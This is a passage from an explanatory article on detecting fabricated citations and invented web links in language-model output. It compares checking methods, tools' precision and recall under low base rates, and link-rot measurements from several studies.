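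If a title contains a colon or a question mark, the program also compares its parts separately, so that a genuine reference isn't rejected for leaving out the subtitle. A part must contain at least three substantive words, presumably because a shorter one could match many works, so a citation that gave only "Self-Refine" would still score 21 percent. The program compares titles only with titles, never with the whole citation, because the name of a conference in the citation could otherwise match the record of the conference's proceedings.

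### If the program checks only the DOI

This work would be unnecessary if it were enough to check that the DOI resolves. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) provide data to test this in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six literature reviews, two each on major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. They searched by hand for all 176 works it cited and, like Walters and Wilder, counted a citation as real if its title and authors closely matched those of an existing work.

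By this standard, 35 citations were invented, and 33 of those had DOIs. Twelve of the DOIs did not resolve. The other 21 led to real but unrelated articles, so a program that tested only whether a DOI resolves would have passed them.

GPT-4o also got the DOI wrong in 51 of the 135 citations of real works that had one (38 percent), while it made mistakes in the author list in 15 percent of real citations. This is probably because a DOI's suffix can be an arbitrary string, which a model has to have memorised because it can't work it out from the title or authors. Inventing a plausible DOI is much easier. For example, Linardon and colleagues' own article has the DOI 10.2196/80371, and a model that has learned the publisher's prefix and the usual length of the number may well produce the DOI of another of the publisher's articles by chance.

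If the program also requires the DOI to lead to the cited title, it catches every invented citation that has a DOI, but it flags the real works with wrong DOIs too. A title search can then separate the two groups:

| Rule | Flagged among 33 invented citations | Flagged among 135 citations of real works |
|---|---|---|
| The DOI must resolve | 12 | Unknown, at most 51 |
| The DOI must lead to the cited title | 33 | 51 |
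| If the DOI fails or leads elsewhere, a title search must find the work | 33, if none has a real work's title | 0, if the search finds every real work |

The figure in the first row is unknown because Linardon and colleagues did not report how many of the 51 wrong DOIs were dead. Under the second rule, the program would flag 84 citations, but only 33 of them (39 percent) would be invented. An editor who rejected papers on that basis would mostly be rejecting them for wrong DOIs.

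With the title search, a real work with a wrong DOI counts as a metadata error, which an author can correct. İlter's procedure would classify the 21 invented citations with other articles' DOIs as identifier mismatches, as long as no record reached 85 percent. It would classify the 12 with dead DOIs as "not found", or as partial matches if their titles resembled those of real papers.

The conditions in the last row take work to meet. Linardon and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat, then browsed the journals where missing articles should have been. A program that searches two databases will miss some real works. It will also have trouble with wrong titles, which GPT-4o gave in 22 of its 141 citations of real works. And it would misclassify an invented citation as a metadata error if the citation used a real work's title.

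Eight of the 176 citations, two invented and six real, had no DOI, so they would count as not checked under the first two rules.

### An identifier and a name that must agree

Requiring the DOI and the title to match the same record makes the pair a composite key, like requiring a clerk to enter the customer's name along with the number. The same method works for other identifiers that models invent. For example, the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do, gives each term an identifier and an official label. LinkML's *Anti-Hallucination Guardrails*, part of the manual for a data-validation tool, recommends having the model supply both so that the tool can check one against the other.

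In one of its examples, a model describes the gene BRCA1 with the identifier GO:9999999, which an ordinary existence check would reject because no such term exists. In another, the model gives the identifier GO:0005515 with the label "DNA binding". This identifier exists, but its official label is "protein binding". A program that checked only the identifier would accept the entry and record that BRCA1 binds proteins, although the model had written that it binds DNA. The tool reports the mismatch but leaves someone else to determine whether the identifier or the label is wrong.

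The tool also checks whether the term is of a permitted kind. LinkML's sample schema accepts only biological processes. Protein binding (GO:0005515) belongs to a different branch of the ontology, molecular function, so this check should reject it even when its label is correct.

LinkML argues that a model is much less likely to guess two linked facts correctly than to invent one plausible identifier, though it gives no figures. The argument depends on the model producing both facts itself. LinkML also suggests sending error messages back to the model so that it can try again, but the sample message contains the expected label, "protein binding". A model could copy that label and keep the identifier, and the two would match even if the term was wrong for the gene.

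Exact comparison works here because each term has one official label in a closed register. A paper's title can change between versions, and authors cite it in many forms. A citation checker therefore has to accept near matches, even though some invented references are also near matches.

### References made from real parts

Four of the chimeric references that İlter found, each put together partly from details of real publications, show how such entries get past different checks:

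| Real work | Identifier in the reference | Title in the reference | Authors in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Correct arXiv number | Last word changed | Eight names, none correct |
| CodeMixBench | Correct arXiv number | Subtitle rewritten | First surname correct, two wrong co-authors |
| ContrastiveMix | Correct form and prefix for the cited venue | Second half changed | Three names, none correct |
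| A study of moral bias in language models | Correct form and prefix for the cited venue | Rewritten | First three surnames correct |

The Self-Refine entry is the invented reference from the worked example. Its arXiv number, 2303.17651, does belong to Self-Refine, so a program that only resolved the number would accept the reference, and a reader who followed the link would find a paper with nearly the right title. But the entry's author list is wrong. *Not the Example, but the Process* (2026) cites the paper correctly and lists Aman Madaan and 14 others, none of whom is among the eight people in the chimeric entry.

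The ContrastiveMix entry is in the reference list of *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025), a survey of research on mixing languages. It describes a long paper by Lin, Chen and Liu on understanding spoken language. The real ContrastiveMix is a short paper by Do, Lee and Hwang on searching for information across languages. The survey cites that paper too, so its list contains both the real reference and a distorted version of it. Both entries have the same distinctive name and the same conference, so somebody skimming the list could easily take them for two papers from one project.

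The same survey contains the CodeMixBench entry. The real paper, *CodeMixBench* (Sheokand and Sawant, 2025), tests how well models write computer code when the instructions mix English with another language. In the chimeric entry, Sheokand has a different first name, Sawant is missing, and two people named Kumar are the co-authors. The same two names appear on another entry in the list, for a paper İlter could find no trace of.

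A reader can't tell from a reference alone how it was produced. İlter points out that an author writing from memory, or a reference manager that imported faulty data, could produce some of the same errors. But an author making independent mistakes would be unlikely to list the same two wrong co-authors on different papers.

### Adding authors to the key

Since the Self-Refine entry has the right identifier and most of the right title, the obvious remedy is to compare authors as well. Abbonato's tool, CheckIfExist, gives them a lot of weight. It first asks Crossref for three candidate records and turns to Semantic Scholar if Crossref has none. If the best candidate scores below 70 or any detail disagrees, it queries both Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists. When the title is more than 80 percent similar but fewer than 90 percent of the authors match, it computes

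confidence = S_title − 0.5 × (100 − S_author)

where both scores run from 0 to 100. A citation with a perfect title and no correct author gets 100 − 50 = 50. Further penalties then apply, including 10 to 20 points for each name that looks invented. With half the authors correct, the score before penalties would be 75.

Comparing databases can also mark real authors as suspect. The published pseudocode confirms an author only if Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex all list that person, and it treats every other author found in the records as suspect. If Semantic Scholar doesn't have the paper, the whole author list becomes suspect, even if it is correct. In the prose, Abbonato describes a milder rule that flags names found in only one of the databases or in none. The pseudocode also has no separate path for a failed query, so a timeout could have the same effect as a missing record.

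İlter compared authors in a second pass, on references that the first pass had left in doubt. The program searched again by title and looked in the citation for the surnames of the best record's first three authors. This check flagged only two of the nine chimeric references in the audit. For most of the others, the altered title no longer led to the real paper, so the program had no correct author list to compare.

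The last row of the table shows another kind of failure. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) cites a paper on biases in language models by Patrick Schramowski, Ceyda Turan, Nora Andersen and others. The reference resembles a work by Patrick Schramowski, Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen and others, which has a different title and appeared in a different journal. Comparing full first names would reveal the difference, but many citation styles print only initials and surnames, which match for all three people.

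A checker could require every field to match. That would catch all four references in the table, but it would also flag real works cited with errors. In Linardon and colleagues' study, 64 of GPT-4o's 141 citations of real works had at least one error.

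## How often does the check flag real references and miss invented ones?

Requiring a citation to match a record more closely catches more invented references but also flags more real ones. When Badalova and Mayr ran five checking tools on the same references, the tool that missed the fewest bad ones also flagged half of the good ones. An author tidying a list of forty entries can tolerate that. An editor searching thousands of published references has a much bigger problem, because so few are invented that nearly every flag will be false.

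### Five tools, 104 references

*Recall* is the share of bad references that a checker flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. A checker that flags every reference has perfect recall, so recall means little without precision. The *false-positive rate* is the share of good references that the checker flags.

Badalova and Mayr took 104 references from three scholarly documents and checked each one by hand. They judged 71 to be good and 33 to be problematic. Their counts for the five tools give these rates:

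| Tool | Bad references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 47% |

For four of the tools, about half the flags were wrong. HalRef's precision was no better than the 32 percent a program would get by flagging all 104 references. HalRef's developer built it for the ACL conferences' page layout, so it may have misread documents in other layouts. Badalova and Mayr trace the tools' errors to badly extracted PDF text, formatting quirks, gaps in the databases and limits on automated queries.

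The test is small: it has only 71 good references, so RefChecker's actual false-positive rate could plausibly be from 39 to 62 percent, even if the three documents were typical. Of the 33 bad references, 26 came from one document. "Problematic" references also include real works cited with a wrong venue, a dead DOI or an outdated publication status, so we can't read the 97 percent as RefChecker's recall for invented references alone.

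### When one reference in 700 is invented

Almost a third of the references in that test were bad. This share is the *base rate*, and in published papers the base rate of invented references is far lower. İlter's re-audit of survey papers put it at 0.14 percent, or about 14 in 10,000. Suppose RefChecker made errors at the same rates on 10,000 references of that kind:

- Of the 14 invented references, it would flag 14 × 32/33, or about 13.6.
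- Of the 9,986 real references, it would flag 9,986 × 36/71, or about 5,063.

An editor would have about 14 true flags buried among some 5,000 false ones. Precision would fall from 47 percent to 0.3 percent, although the tool itself would be no worse than before. At five minutes per flag, someone would spend over 400 hours ruling out real works. The general formula is

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

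where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate. If b is small and r is close to 1, precision reaches 50 percent only when f is about as small as b. Here that means flagging no more than about 14 of every 10,000 real references.

No tool in *HALLMARK* (2026) comes near that. The benchmark covers 13 checkers, 12 of them language models given no examples, and their false-positive rates range from 4.3 to 70.2 percent. Even the lowest rate would produce 429 false flags in 10,000 references, compared with at most 14 true ones. *HALLMARK* identifies the false-positive rate, rather than recall, as the main obstacle to using such tools.

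Some evaluations don't measure how often a checker flags real references. In *Hallucination Detector* (2026), a checker flagged 94 of 100 invented references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The test included no real references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100.

The base-rate calculation is harsh in counting only flags on invented references as correct. According to CIDRAP, systematic reviews have found errors of some kind in about one in four references in medical journals. If an editor wanted to find all of those errors, the base rate would be 25 percent, and about 39 percent of RefChecker's flags would be correct. That is tolerable for proofreading a bibliography, but the same flags would be almost worthless as evidence that an author had cited a work that doesn't exist.

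### How 17 percent became 0.14 percent

In January 2026 İlter posted an audit of 50 recent survey papers on language models, reporting that 939 of their 5,514 citations (17.0 percent) led to no digital object. İlter called these citations phantoms, described an "equilibrium of decay" in the literature and argued that 17.0 percent was a lower bound. A reader, Rafał Wrona, then asked how the figure related to the paper's own breakdown of failures. İlter rechecked the data and withdrew the result in November.

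Most of the problems began with text extracted from PDF files, which was missing many spaces between words. The program looked for DOIs with a greedy pattern, which matches as many permitted characters as it can. If the space after a DOI was missing, the pattern also matched the start of the web link that followed, and the program tried to resolve the whole string. Of 154 citations that it classified as broken links, 116 had extra text of this kind and 33 were missing their endings. The records for these citations carried the note "confirmed hallucination". Missing spaces also prevented genuine titles from matching.

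İlter traced each of the 939 phantoms back to the authors' own source files:

| What the "phantom" turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A reference that the new program verified automatically | 652 |
| A real work with a wrong identifier, grey literature, or a reference the program could not check | 42 |
| A reference that İlter reviewed by hand and did not find to be invented | 37 |
| No reference at all, probably a piece of a table, a caption or a broken line | 208 |

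None of the 939 references was invented, so the original program's precision in detecting invented references was zero. It had also failed to extract any citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained a third of all the references. İlter later found 13 invented references. Nine were in those 16 papers, and the original program had not flagged the other four either, so its recall was also zero.

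For the second audit, İlter read the references from the LaTeX source and used the stricter lookup, which treats a failed query as "not checked". The audit covered 9,281 references, of which 9,012 were checkable scholarly works. Thirteen of these were invented, a rate of 0.14 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.25 percent). Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, and 46 of the 50 papers had none.

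Even the improved program did not find these 13 by itself. Its first pass marked 49 references as "not found" or "identifier mismatch", the outcomes that suggest invention, but only five of the 13 were among them. It classed the other eight as partial matches because they were chimeric or otherwise close to real titles, and it put 269 references that were not invented in the same class. As a detector of invented references, the first pass had a precision of 10 percent and a recall of 38 percent. To find all 13, İlter had to go through 326 doubtful references, 96 percent of which were not invented.

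The true number could be higher, because İlter did not review the 8,645 verified references by hand or compare their authors. A reference with a real title and invented authors could therefore have passed. Denny and colleagues found this pattern in 17 of the 30 invented references they confirmed. Also, no independent second reviewer checked the verdicts on the doubtful references, which were drafted with the help of the AI model Claude.

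The first version's error would have mattered less if İlter had also run the same program on papers from before 2023. Subtracting that baseline, as Zhao and colleagues did, removes errors that stay constant over time. Without it, the output did not distinguish damaged DOIs from invented ones.

### Real works that no index holds

Even with cleaner text, the check still flags real works that are missing from incomplete registers. After a second search, İlter's program still had not found 138 references. Only seven of these, about one in twenty, were invented. Another 57 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and other grey literature, 43 were real works that İlter located, and 13 were real works missing from the indexes the program had searched. Most of the rest were damaged entries for real works.

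A thesis may exist only in a university's repository, and a government report may be on only one website. An index may list a book but not its chapters, or list a foreign-language article only under a translated title. Adding a fourth or fifth database reduces the number of missing works, but no number of databases will include every work. For this reason, *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of language models' answers to orthodontic questions, calls a citation "non-retrievable" when every search finds nothing, but does not define fabrication that way.

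Some parts of the open register are closed, however. The proceedings of a conference have a table of contents, and if a supposed paper is not in it, the citation is wrong about where the paper appeared. Denny and colleagues used this kind of evidence when a citation gave page 974 of a conference's 2023 proceedings as a paper's first page, because no paper starts there. A failed search is much stronger evidence when the databases fully cover the journal named in the citation than when they barely cover it.

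*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the print version of the *Nature* article on Cabanac's phantom citation, describes how *Nature*'s news team checked the 100 most suspicious of more than 4,000 publications. Grounded AI's software had ranked the publications, treating a citation as especially suspect if it named a well-indexed journal but the article could not be found. The reporters confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of the 100 and found that the references in 22 were genuine. They could not settle the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

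The *Nature* article has different titles in print and online. A title check would reject a correct citation of the print version if it compared it with the online title, "Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature".

Errors in the publisher's data can also make a correct reference look wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the records of ACM, the computing society. The most common explanation, in 229 cases, was that the reference was correct in the paper but garbled in ACM's data. In one case, the author "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". Of the 464 references they listed as possibly invented, using both author mismatches and failed title searches, only 30 turned out to be invented.

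### Why benchmark scores look better

Published scores for newer checkers are much higher than one would expect from these results. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches several databases for the closest real work and has a language model rate the match from 0 to 10. A score below 1.25 means a major hallucination, in which the cited work doesn't exist. A score of 7.25 or more means an exact citation, and scores in between mean a minor hallucination, a real work with some wrong details.

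They tested it with 982 physics citations. They left 356 unchanged, had GPT-4o-mini introduce small errors into 300, and had it rewrite 326 as plausible papers that don't exist. After using 190 citations to set the thresholds, they measured performance on the other 792 by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The system scored 98.3 out of 100 on invented works, 86.1 on exact citations and 81.7 on minor errors, for an average of 88.7. The best general-purpose model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and worked examples, averaged 82.9. Without either, the same model averaged 68.7.

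A third of the citations were invented, which by itself raises precision. Every real citation referred to a work that Khajavi and colleagues knew to be retrievable, and 85 percent of them were on arXiv. The set therefore leaves out most of the theses, reports and unindexed works that produced so many false alarms in İlter's audit. The invented citations were also fairly easy to detect, because GPT-4o-mini changed the title, authors, year and identifier together. A real title with altered authors counts here as a minor error, the category in which the system did worst.

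Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, offer a better comparison, because they tested eight systems on two sets of references. They made the bad references in the first set by altering real ones, and collected those in the second from actual manuscripts. Bad references include real works with wrong details, and they make up 41 percent of the generated set and 14 percent of the real-world set. Five of the systems performed as follows:

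| System | Recall, generated set | Recall, real-world set | Real references flagged, generated set | Real references flagged, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 95.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 75.2% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 72.4% | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 74.7% | 93.8% | 26.2% |

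CiteAudit, their own system, did best on the real-world set, but its precision dropped from 94.7 to 74.9 percent. Most of that drop comes from the smaller share of invented references in the real-world set. Even if its error rates had been the same on both sets, its precision would have fallen to about 81 percent. With 14 invented references in 10,000, its precision would be about 2.5 percent.

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the generated set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set. Shi and colleagues argue that the two sets give consistent results, citing a statistical test in which GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught the same share of bad references in both. But the test covered only bad references, and GPTZero's false-positive rate nearly tripled from one set to the other. The generated set is therefore a poor guide to how often a tool will flag real references.

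### The filters behind the *Lancet* count

The audit in *The Lancet* reached a precision of 91 percent, although only about one in 24,000 of the references it checked was invented. In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) explain that they and their colleagues left out the 23 percent of references that had no PubMed identifier and compared the rest with the records for their identifiers. They then used pattern matching to remove mismatches caused by badly parsed text.

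Next, a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed flags that came from loose wording. For example, one paper cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". A real paper on the same subject has a longer title that spells out "intellectual disabilities" and mentions the transition to adulthood, so this was probably a careless citation of a real work. The audit then searched the four databases for the remaining references and recorded any it found as reference errors.

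At 91 percent precision, about 364 of the 4,046 references counted as fabricated would be real. That is a false-positive rate of roughly 4 in a million across 97.1 million references. A series of filters can achieve this rate because a real reference is counted as fabricated only if every filter fails to remove it. If three filters each failed to remove 5 percent of real references, and their errors were independent, only about 1 in 8,000 real references would remain after all three. Recall falls in the same way, so three filters that each kept 90 percent of the invented references would together keep 73 percent.

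Topaz and colleagues did not measure recall. Three reviewers assessed 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts, which was enough to estimate precision but not to tell how many invented references the filters had discarded. The filter for loose wording may well have discarded some, since a chimeric reference with an altered title can look like a careless citation. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

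In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, complained that the letter left out considerable detail about the methods. She thought confidence in the findings should depend more on how the team had designed and validated the system than on the headline number.

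### After a flag

A person should search for each flagged reference, and the tool can make that search much shorter by listing the databases it queried, the closest record it found and the fields that differed. Denny and colleagues want checkers to explain each flag in this way and to return the results to authors before peer review. If the outcome was "not checked", the tool should try again.

When a reference was not found, *Nature*'s reporters followed its link or DOI, searched the web, and then looked through the cited journal's archives. If they couldn't get into the archives, they recorded that they were unable to check. After a failed match, Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as invented only if they found no corresponding paper, or if the nearest one differed on at least two key details, such as title and authors.

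The number of flagged references in a paper helps to decide which papers to check first. Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference in only 5 percent of papers with one flag, 14 percent with two, 41 percent with three and 77 percent with four or more. Random extraction errors seldom produce several flags in one reference list. But a conference that investigated only papers with four or more flags would have found 59 of the 295 affected papers, because most had only one or two flags.

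Checking flags by hand is feasible if the software is selective enough. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and sent 9,000 of them (1.3 percent) to people to check. Its tool had flagged 47 percent of the real references in Shi and colleagues' second set, so the company presumably used different settings or an extra filter for ICLR. The conference rejected the submissions in which it found hallucinated references, but told Naddaf and Quill only that about 1,000 submissions had contained flagged citations.

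If the search fails, the editor can ask the author for a copy of the work. This is equivalent to Codd's "interrogating its environment", and it works even for a thesis that no database lists. According to Retraction Watch, Taylor & Francis already returns manuscripts with doubtful references to their authors, and usually rejects a manuscript if such references make up more than a small proportion of the list or seriously damage the manuscript's integrity.

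People disagree about what should happen to a published paper once someone confirms that it cites an invented reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want such papers retracted, since authors are responsible for everything in them. Topaz would retract a paper if its conclusions depend on the invented references, but thinks a correction is more proportionate for one or two incidental ones. When his team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 percent of the affected papers. The dental journal that cited Cabanac's non-existent *Nature* article did correct the citation in March to point to his preprint, after he reported it in January.

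## What does a dead or working web link show?

Models that search the web mostly cite pages by their address. Web pages have no equivalent of Crossref, so a program has to check such a reference by requesting the page from its site. A failed request may mean that the model invented the address or that a real page has gone offline. Even if the request succeeds, the page that loads may be an error message, or its text may have changed since the model cited it.

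### What a server's reply means

In the address example.org/reports/2019, "example.org" is the domain name and "/reports/2019" is the path. Domain names have registers, because a domain works only once somebody has registered it. But whoever runs the site decides which paths exist, can change them at any time and doesn't have to publish a list, so the only way to check whether a path works is to request it.

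The server's reply begins with a three-digit status code. Four of the codes in RFC Editor's *RFC 9110*, the current standard, matter most here:

| Code | Name | What a link checker learns |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | OK | The server sent something |
| 403 | Forbidden | The server refused the request, and the page may exist |
| 404 | Not Found | The server has no page to show at this address now |
| 410 | Gone | The owner has removed the page for good |

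A 404 error does not prove that a cited page never existed. The page may exist, because the HTTP standard's definition of 404, quoted in API Handyman's *Choosing HTTP status codes Series*, includes cases where the server "is not willing to disclose that one exists". According to MDN's *404 Not Found*, the code doesn't indicate whether the absence is temporary or permanent, and common causes include mistyped addresses and pages moved without a redirect. A 410 code would distinguish a removed page from an invented one, but the 2014 version of the standard, which Search Candy reproduces, lets the server's owner decide whether to use it.

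### Dead links in models' answers

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to distinguish invented addresses from pages that had vanished. They requested every link in the answers that ten models and agents with web access had given to 100 research questions. They counted a link as dead if the request returned an error code, failed to connect or timed out. They excluded code 403, which publishers' sites often send to any automated visitor.

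They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, they called the link stale, meaning that a real page had gone offline. If it had none, they classed the link as hallucinated. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of links were dead and 3 to 13 percent had no archived copy. These are some of the results, in percent of each system's links:

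| System | Links | Dead | No archived copy | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |

Rao and colleagues report a total of 53,090 links, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the benchmark they used.

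The first two systems are deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend patterns from addresses it has retrieved, while OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not test this without access to the systems' internals. Together the two agents had a rate of 10.7 percent, against 4.8 percent for the eight ordinary models with search. Google's agent supplied 73 percent of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a rate below the ordinary models' average, so the combined rate doesn't show that agents in general invent more addresses.

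All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 later models on 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94 to 100 percent of links worked, although the linked pages supported a far smaller share of the claims. For two open models, 81 and 84 percent of links worked. Pages that blocked the checking program counted as failures, so the share of links that were invented is probably smaller than the share that failed.

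In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied Rao and colleagues' categories to links in chats donated by 613 users and in answers from models including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-4.3. Only 1 to 2 percent of the links were classified as hallucinated. Some of those had appeared in the search results the model received, so the model can't have invented them and the label was almost certainly wrong.

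### From "no archived copy" to "never existed"

The Wayback Machine is an open register, so a missing copy doesn't prove that a page never existed, and may be only weak evidence of it. For *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), the Internet Archive looked up about a million general web pages from 2013 to 2023, all of which had once been online. By 2023, 27 percent were dead, and the archive had copies of only about half of the dead pages. Under Rao and colleagues' rule, the other half would count as hallucinated.

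In another sample, 40 percent of the links from *New York Times* articles published in 2013 were dead, and the archive had copies of nearly all of them. But the archive took these links from articles it had saved, so it was more likely to have saved the linked pages too.

These two samples give a rough range for the number of real pages among the supposed inventions. If the archive holds a share c of real pages that have died, then each stale link implies (1 − c)/c real dead links without a copy:

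invented ≈ n − s × (1 − c)/c

Here n is the share of links with no archived copy and s is the share that are stale. For three of the systems, the estimates are as follows:

| System | No archived copy | Invented, if the archive has half of dead pages | Invented, if it has 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 13.3% | 8.1% | 13.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.5% | 0% | 3.2% |
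| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2% | 0% | 2.9% |

Google's agent probably invented many addresses. Its unarchived links could all have been real pages only if the archive had saved no more than 28 percent of pages that are now dead. The results for the other two systems are consistent with no invented addresses.

The archive probably covers cited pages better than random ones, which favours the last column. But it has large gaps on sites that models often cite. In August 2025, Reddit announced that it would block the Wayback Machine from saving anything except Reddit's homepage, according to a Verge report quoted by Simon Willison. In a second test by Rao and colleagues, 18 percent of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit.

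Rao and colleagues nevertheless call their rates conservative lower bounds. One reason they give is that the archive is incomplete, but that inflates the count of hallucinated links, as they acknowledge in the same footnote. Another is that they excluded links that returned code 403. They opened 383 pages that had returned this code in a real browser and judged 99.7 percent not to be dead. If that is right, the exclusion hides very few invented addresses, so it does little to make the rate a lower bound. For 84 percent of these pages, however, the browser also reached a paywall or a block page, which shows that the site is running, but the page itself might not exist. Such links belong under "not checked".

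The same audit points to an error in the other direction. The main test counts a link as dead if the page returns code 429, which means the program is making requests too quickly, but almost every page that had returned this code turned out to be live. Because there are errors in both directions and their relative size wasn't measured, the published rates are estimates rather than lower bounds.

Four OpenAI models with search produced about 109 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models invented them all, which is possible, but damaged addresses could produce the same result. If a link in the answer ends in a tracking tag or a stray bracket, the archive may hold the page under the clean address and still return nothing. Rao and colleagues extracted the links by pattern matching, the step that ruined İlter's first audit.

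### Pages that load without being the cited page

Some sites send code 200, meaning success, for any path, so invented addresses on them never show up as dead. An error page sent with a success code is called a *soft 404*. In October 2026, Zhang requested addresses made of 16 random characters from 1,507 sites (*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, 2026). No such pages should exist, but 13.1 percent of the sites that replied sent code 200. If models' invented addresses pointed to similar sites, a status check would miss about one in eight.

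The content of the reply doesn't always show the error. A model labelled 172 of these replies and classed 98 as an error page or a substitute page and 32 as an empty frame, but 28 looked like ordinary content. A site's homepage, for example, looks normal even when the server returns it for a meaningless address.

Zhang also requested 7,293 pages from popular sites, from lists that sites publish for AI tools, and from the sources cited in a set of AI answers. Of the replies with code 200, 20.9 percent lacked the page's main content. Some contained a test to keep out bots. Others contained only menus, because the text appears after a browser runs the page's scripts. A reader might see these pages without difficulty, so a checker should record them as not checked. But error pages and advertisements on expired domains no longer contain the cited content. When Zhang counted them as dead, the share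 of dead links among the cited sources rose from 11.8 to 16.0 percent.

A checker can detect many soft 404s by also requesting a made-up address. The method in *Quantifying Orphaned Annotations in Hypothes.is* (2015) adds random characters to the link's address and downloads both versions. If both return code 200 and their content is at least 93 percent identical, the original link probably leads to an error page too. Zhang combined a looser version of this comparison with two other signs, a redirect from a specific page to the homepage and a text shorter than 930 characters. Together, the three signs caught 86 percent of the unusable replies and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the usable ones. A genuine but very short page would fail the length test.

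### Pages that disappear or change

Many web pages disappear within a few years. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* reports that 38 percent of a sample of pages from 2013 were inaccessible by October 2023, along with about a fifth of those from 2021 and 8 percent of those collected in 2023. Eleven percent of the reference links on English Wikipedia pages were dead. Pew counted a page as inaccessible only if it returned one of nine conclusive errors, so these figures exclude soft 404s and altered pages.

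*Link rot* occurs when web links stop working because the pages they point to have been moved or deleted. In a database, rules such as RESTRICT and CASCADE keep a deletion from leaving broken references behind. The owner of a web page, however, usually doesn't know who links to it and can delete it without consulting anyone. Links to the deleted page stay in place and fail when somebody follows them. If a page moves, a redirect to its new address can keep old links working, much as a database's update rule keeps references valid, but only if the owner sets up the redirect and maintains it.

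A page's text can also change while its address stays the same, which researchers call *content drift*. A database's foreign key doesn't prevent this kind of change either. If a clerk replaces Omar Haddad's name with someone else's in row 2 of the customers table, his orders still point to a valid customer.

The measured rate of drift depends on what counts as a change. Jones and colleagues found in 2016 that over 75 percent of the web references they examined in scholarly articles led to content that had changed since the citation, according to *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026). A later study of doctoral theses put the figure at about 50 percent. Many of these changes may not involve the cited passage.

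Zhang took claims that passages from cited pages had supported in 2023 and had a model judge whether the pages still supported them in October 2026. When every reply with code 200 counted as the page, support seemed to have vanished in 21.9 percent of cases. The figure fell to 5.8 percent after Zhang excluded replies without usable content, so most of the apparent drift came from error pages, bot checks and incomplete downloads. The 5.8 percent is approximate, because the same model made all the judgements and the two groups of pages may have differed in difficulty.

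### Saved copies and hashes

An archived snapshot preserves a page's content and records the date. If a citation links to a snapshot from the day the author read the page, a later reader can see the same text even if the original has changed or disappeared. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* describes Robust Links, a proposal to archive a page when it is cited and add machine-readable details to the link, so that a reader can open either the live page or the saved one. The Internet Archive reports that volunteers and bots have repaired more than 30 million broken links on Wikipedia and other wikis, often by pointing them to the Wayback Machine.

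A *content hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly changes it. Someone who stores a page's hash with the citation can later test whether a copy is identical to the page the author saw. Nobody can recover the page from the hash, so this test requires that somebody has kept a copy.

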